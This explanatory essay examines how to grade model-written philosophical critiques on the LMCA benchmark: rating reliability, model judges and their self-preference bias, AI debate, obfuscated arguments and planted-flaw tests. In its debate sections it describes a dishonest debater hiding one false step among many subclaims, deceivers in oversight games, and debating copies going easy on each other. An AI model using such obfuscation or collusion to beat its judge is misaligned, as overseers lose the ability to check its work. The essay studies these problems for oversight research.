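The simplest remedy is to collect more ratings. LMCA's estimated ceiling of 85 implies that its ratings have a reliability of about 0.72. Doubling the number of independent ratings per critique would raise the reliability to 0.84 and a perfect judge's score to about 92, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Quadrupling them would raise that score to about 96. Strong models' scores could then differ more, but averaging removes only the mistakes that raters make independently.

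Discussion is slower. The raters in the 52-critique test spent seven to eight hours in meetings. If four people attended throughout, that comes to about 30 hours of work, or 35 minutes per critique, on top of the original ratings. At the same rate, discussing all of LMCA would take more than 800 hours of work.

Emery Cooper rechecked only the critiques on which a strong model and the expert differed most. This takes much less work, but it misses mistakes that the expert and the model share. In the earlier example with 100 critiques, the rater rechecked all 32 disagreements and still missed the four shared mistakes among the 68 agreements.

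Rechecking a random sample of the agreements would help estimate how many shared mistakes remain. If the rater rechecked half of the 68 and found two mistakes, the best guess would be two more in the other half. But the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 1% to 20%, so the other half could contain as many as seven. If the agreements are mixed with the disagreements, the rater also doesn't know which of her ratings differ from the model's, so she can't simply defer to it. Rechecking doesn't help with a firmly held mistaken belief, because she would give the same rating again.

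Showing raters a model's verdict and reasons can also help during the recheck. In the 52-critique test, Cooper and colleagues report a subjective impression that the verdicts added little to the benefit of double-checking alone, but they had no comparison group. They could have measured the effect by hiding the verdicts on a random half of the critiques.

The result might also be different today. The best model judge in that test, GPT-5, was further from the group's final average than Cooper's first ratings were, so she was getting advice from a weaker judge. A stronger model would probably catch more of her mistakes, but its wrong verdicts would be harder to resist. The test also can't show how useful models are for choosing which ratings to recheck, because Cooper rechecked nearly all of them.

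Researchers can also choose material that people rate more reliably. Cooper and colleagues suggest favouring positions that can only be refuted by a detailed critique, because raters are less likely to read a sophisticated argument into a vague text than to read a simple argument into it. However, the benchmark would then contain fewer short objections, which include some of the best in philosophy.

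### Using a model as the judge

Existing human ratings do not cover an argument that a model has just written. Cooper and colleagues therefore have a second model (model B) rate what the first (model A) wrote, giving it the rubric and, as examples, critiques of the same position with the experts' ratings. The examples show model B how the experts applied the rubric to this position, such as whether they treated a certain objection as "priced in", and how high or low their ratings tend to be. Anyone testing whether model A can write a very strong critique needs a 0.9 from model B to mean roughly what it would mean from an expert.

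Cooper and colleagues describe model B's ratings as "fairly accurate" but give no figure in their announcement. Anyone with access to the dataset could calculate one by hiding the expert rating of an existing critique, showing model B the others and comparing its rating with the hidden one. The result might still overstate model B's accuracy on new critiques, because the model-written critiques in the 2025 version came from older models, and a newer model may make mistakes that none of the examples illustrate.

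LMCA averages only 2.6 critiques per position, so model B often has few examples to learn from. Model B may also copy the quirks of whoever rated them. If its examples included the freedom critique with Cooper's rating of 0.35, it might give low ratings to other thought experiments about freedom, which her three colleagues would probably have rated higher.

Small random errors in the judge's ratings matter more when a model can try many times. Suppose model A writes 16 critiques that all deserve 0.5, and the judge, model B, rates them with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 16 ratings will be about 0.68 on average. A developer who kept only that critique would think model A had written a critique well above its usual standard.

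### Whether models favour their own work

Model judges may also overrate their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every model, including those whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest, placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Answer quality, answer order and explicit knowledge of which model wrote each answer did not explain the bias.

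This bias is large compared with the differences between some of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30, Claude Sonnet 5 had 4.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 4.62, so any of the three could probably have ranked above the other two if it had been the only judge. Averaging over all eight judges reduces the effect on a model's rank to about 1.22/8 = 0.15 places, and the other models get a similar boost from their own votes.

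Other studies found a less uniform pattern. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 favoured their own output, 9 marked it down (Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most) and 3 showed no measurable bias. More models showed a significant bias, in either direction, on text generation than on any other type of task, probably because text generation is open-ended. Critiques of philosophical positions are also very open-ended, so models may well be biased when grading their own.

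Some of a model's apparent preference for its own answers comes from poor judgement. A model that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it, and its own wrong answers are often among the options. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using the answers of similarly capable models as a baseline. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average, although the figure for Qwen2.5-72B only fell from 54.1% to 20.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 7 of the 11 models still significantly preferred their own answers.

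Self-preference can also be small on work that has no answer key. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges only slightly favoured stories from their own model family. However, judges trained to have different characters gave identical stories different scores, so the choice of judge can matter even without self-preference.

A model can favour its own writing without recognising it. If it favours arguments that appeal to intuition, it will tend to write critiques that rely on them and then rate those critiques highly, even when the author's name is hidden. With mathematics problems, researchers can use the answer key to check whether a model prefers its own answer because of this bias or because the answer is better, but LMCA's new critiques have no answer key.

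Having several models from different developers rate each critique, and ignoring any model's rating of its own work, can reduce bias, but not bias that all the judges share. For example, before its training on expert ratings, Qwen 3.6-27B gave very high ratings to worthless model-written critiques nearly three times as often as to worthless human-written ones. If other models also overrate fluent, confident text, averaging their ratings will preserve the bias.

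### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides who is right. Applied to LMCA, one model would attack a position and another would defend it before a person rated the attack. The judge would only have to recognise flaws that a debater pointed out, rather than find every flaw alone. A defender facing the mistaken Aunt Dahlia reply would need only to explain that premise 1 reports a belief and makes no moral claim.

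Debate can also make long arguments easier to judge. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. The critic says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, one step is left, and the judge has to check only that step.

Cooper and colleagues see their project as a way to make debate work for conceptual questions. They think the case for debate is especially strong in philosophy because there are few alternatives. If a question has an uncontroversial standard of truth, a capable and trustworthy AI system could in principle answer it correctly without human supervision. In philosophy, it is less clear what people could use besides arguments, unless they chose not to use AI at all.

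*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes two 2022 studies in which debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In a 2024 study, models debated about code in front of people who couldn't program, and the results were mostly negative. One possible reason is that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

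More recent results are better but still modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that prior knowledge would not count as a benefit of debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). These percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, so the sample was probably small. After the debate, people were more accurate on the judgements they felt very confident about than they were overall.

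Accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that gain is 1.0, so it is no evidence for the paper's conclusion that the benefit carried over. When weaker language models acted as judges, the effects of debate on accuracy ranged from significant improvements to declines.

Any improvement from debate could come from the information presented rather than the clash between two sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this by comparing debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one AI system. People judged a balanced mix of true and false claims about COVID-19 without access to the underlying sources. The study favoured debate, as its title indicates. However, it measured success by the share of claims that people judged correctly, which nobody could calculate for claims about free will.

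Debate also becomes less dependable as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied games between a supervisor and a system trying to deceive it. In the debate game, more capable supervisors did better while more capable deceivers did not, which is encouraging. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap in ability, but the rates fell in all four as the supervised system got stronger.

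The debate experiment in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* assumed that both debaters try to win. But two copies of the same model might overlook the same flaw, or one might criticize the other less than it could.

The opposite failure can happen when a model critic invents a flaw and the judge, unable to check it, believes it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites studies in which model-written critiques helped people find real flaws in summaries and code but also reported flaws that weren't there. A programmer can run the code to check whether a reported flaw is real, but someone reading a critique of utilitarianism has to think it through, with whatever help the other debater provides.

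### Flaws that nobody can locate

Repeatedly halving an argument to find a mistake works only if the critic knows where the mistake is. In 2020, Beth Barnes, a researcher who ran debate experiments with people, described the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many subclaims, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The critic may be sure that the argument fails but can only guess at the faulty step.

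Suppose an argument needs 100 independent steps, and each seems 99% likely to be true. The chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an honest critic is right to think the argument probably fails. But if exactly one step is false and the critic challenges a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the challenged step is true and the judge sees the critic lose.

Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere. A long moral argument might use the word "harm" thirty times with slight shifts in meaning. A reader could feel certain the conclusion doesn't follow but be unable to say which shift was illegitimate.

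LMCA's rubric includes the clarity rating partly because of obfuscated arguments. The rating penalises critiques whose meaning nobody can determine, but each step of an obfuscated argument can be clear. Under the rubric, raters should also generally give a score of zero to a critique that only says the position doesn't justify its claims. This rule is sensible for grading arguments, since anyone could make that complaint about any position. But it means a model gets no credit for correctly sensing that a long argument has gone wrong somewhere.

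*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different kind of debate, in which one system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover can then dispute one of the estimates, and the debate continues from there. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, and it can do this without locating the flaw. In the example, it could give every step a probability of 99% and still conclude that the argument probably fails.

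This works only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their subclaims. The example isn't stable. If each of its 100 subclaims were 99.9% certain instead of 99%, the chance that all of them were true would rise from 37% to 90%, and few people can tell 99% from 99.9% when judging a philosophical premise. The method therefore rules out some correct but unstable arguments. Arguments with a few strong premises, or with several independent reasons for the same conclusion, should be more stable.

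### Planted and known flaws

People can often insert a mistake that they would struggle to find. An expert who inserts an error into one step of a sound 40-step argument knows where the flaw is, even if a colleague would need days to find it. The expert can therefore grade a judge that is better than either of them at finding flaws.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a group of datasets that applies this idea to solutions in fields such as medicine, science and mathematics. Domain experts validated the errors. Models made some of them naturally, including all the errors in one of the medical datasets. The tested model has to find the error without help, and its answer counts as correct if it matches the experts' description.

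Deciding whether two descriptions match requires judgement. *FindTheFlaws* uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to decide, and acknowledges that this may introduce bias. The location of an error can also be ambiguous, even to people who can see both the correct and the flawed answer. For example, if a solution defines a price as including tax in its second step but treats it as excluding tax in its fifth, either step could count as the mistake.

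By March 2025, leading models had matched or exceeded conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets, but the datasets are still useful for testing other forms of oversight. Researchers can have two strong models debate a flawed solution in front of a weaker judge and see whether the judge finds the known error. But a judge that finds ordinary mistakes might miss one that a capable AI system has tried to hide. *FindTheFlaws* suggests using adversarial training to produce such errors.

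Some conceptual errors are clear enough to insert into an argument on purpose. For example, an author could write that each person wants their own happiness and conclude that each person wants everyone's happiness, a step that both utilitarians and their opponents would reject. The LSAT, the American law school admission test, has related questions with an agreed answer key. Some ask which of several statements would refute an argument if true, which is a yes-or-no version of LMCA's centrality rating. Cooper and colleagues made a few LMCA items from such questions, but most of the questions concern unsuitable subjects.

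A philosophical argument, however, rarely has only one flaw. If the test penalised objections to anything but the planted flaw, a judge would lose points for finding a real problem that the author had missed. If it ignored those objections, a judge could score well by listing every objection it could think of. One way to avoid both problems is to show the judge the original and altered arguments and ask which is better. Both contain the same unplanned flaws, so the answer should depend on the planted one.

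Even then, the test covers only errors that an author can insert on purpose and that experts agree are errors, so it can't cover whether a thought experiment is convincing. A model could find every planted fallacy and still judge poorly how much weight to give an objection, which is much of what LMCA's raters have to decide.

### What people still have to get right

| Method | What people must get right | What could go unnoticed |
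|---|---|---|
| More careful ratings | The rating of each critique | A mistake that the raters share |
| Model judges | The rubric and the example ratings | A weakness common to the judge and the writer |
| Debate | The choice between the two sides | A flaw that neither debater can locate |
| Planted flaws | Whether the altered step is really wrong | Poor judgement where no step is clearly wrong |

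Tests with planted flaws require the least trust in each human judgement, because the author has to be right about only one step. Consistency checks also require little, because people only have to agree on which answers fit together. Model judges require more trust than they seem to, because a few expert ratings can determine the scores of thousands of new critiques of the same position. One bad example can therefore do far more damage than one bad rating in LMCA itself.

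In debate, how much people must trust their own judgement depends on the subject. A debate about the Aunt Dahlia reply would depend on a point of logic, but one about the freedom critique would probably end with one model insisting that the two people without legs are equally unfree and the other insisting that only one of them is unfree. The judge would then have to rely on the same kind of intuition that divided LMCA's raters.
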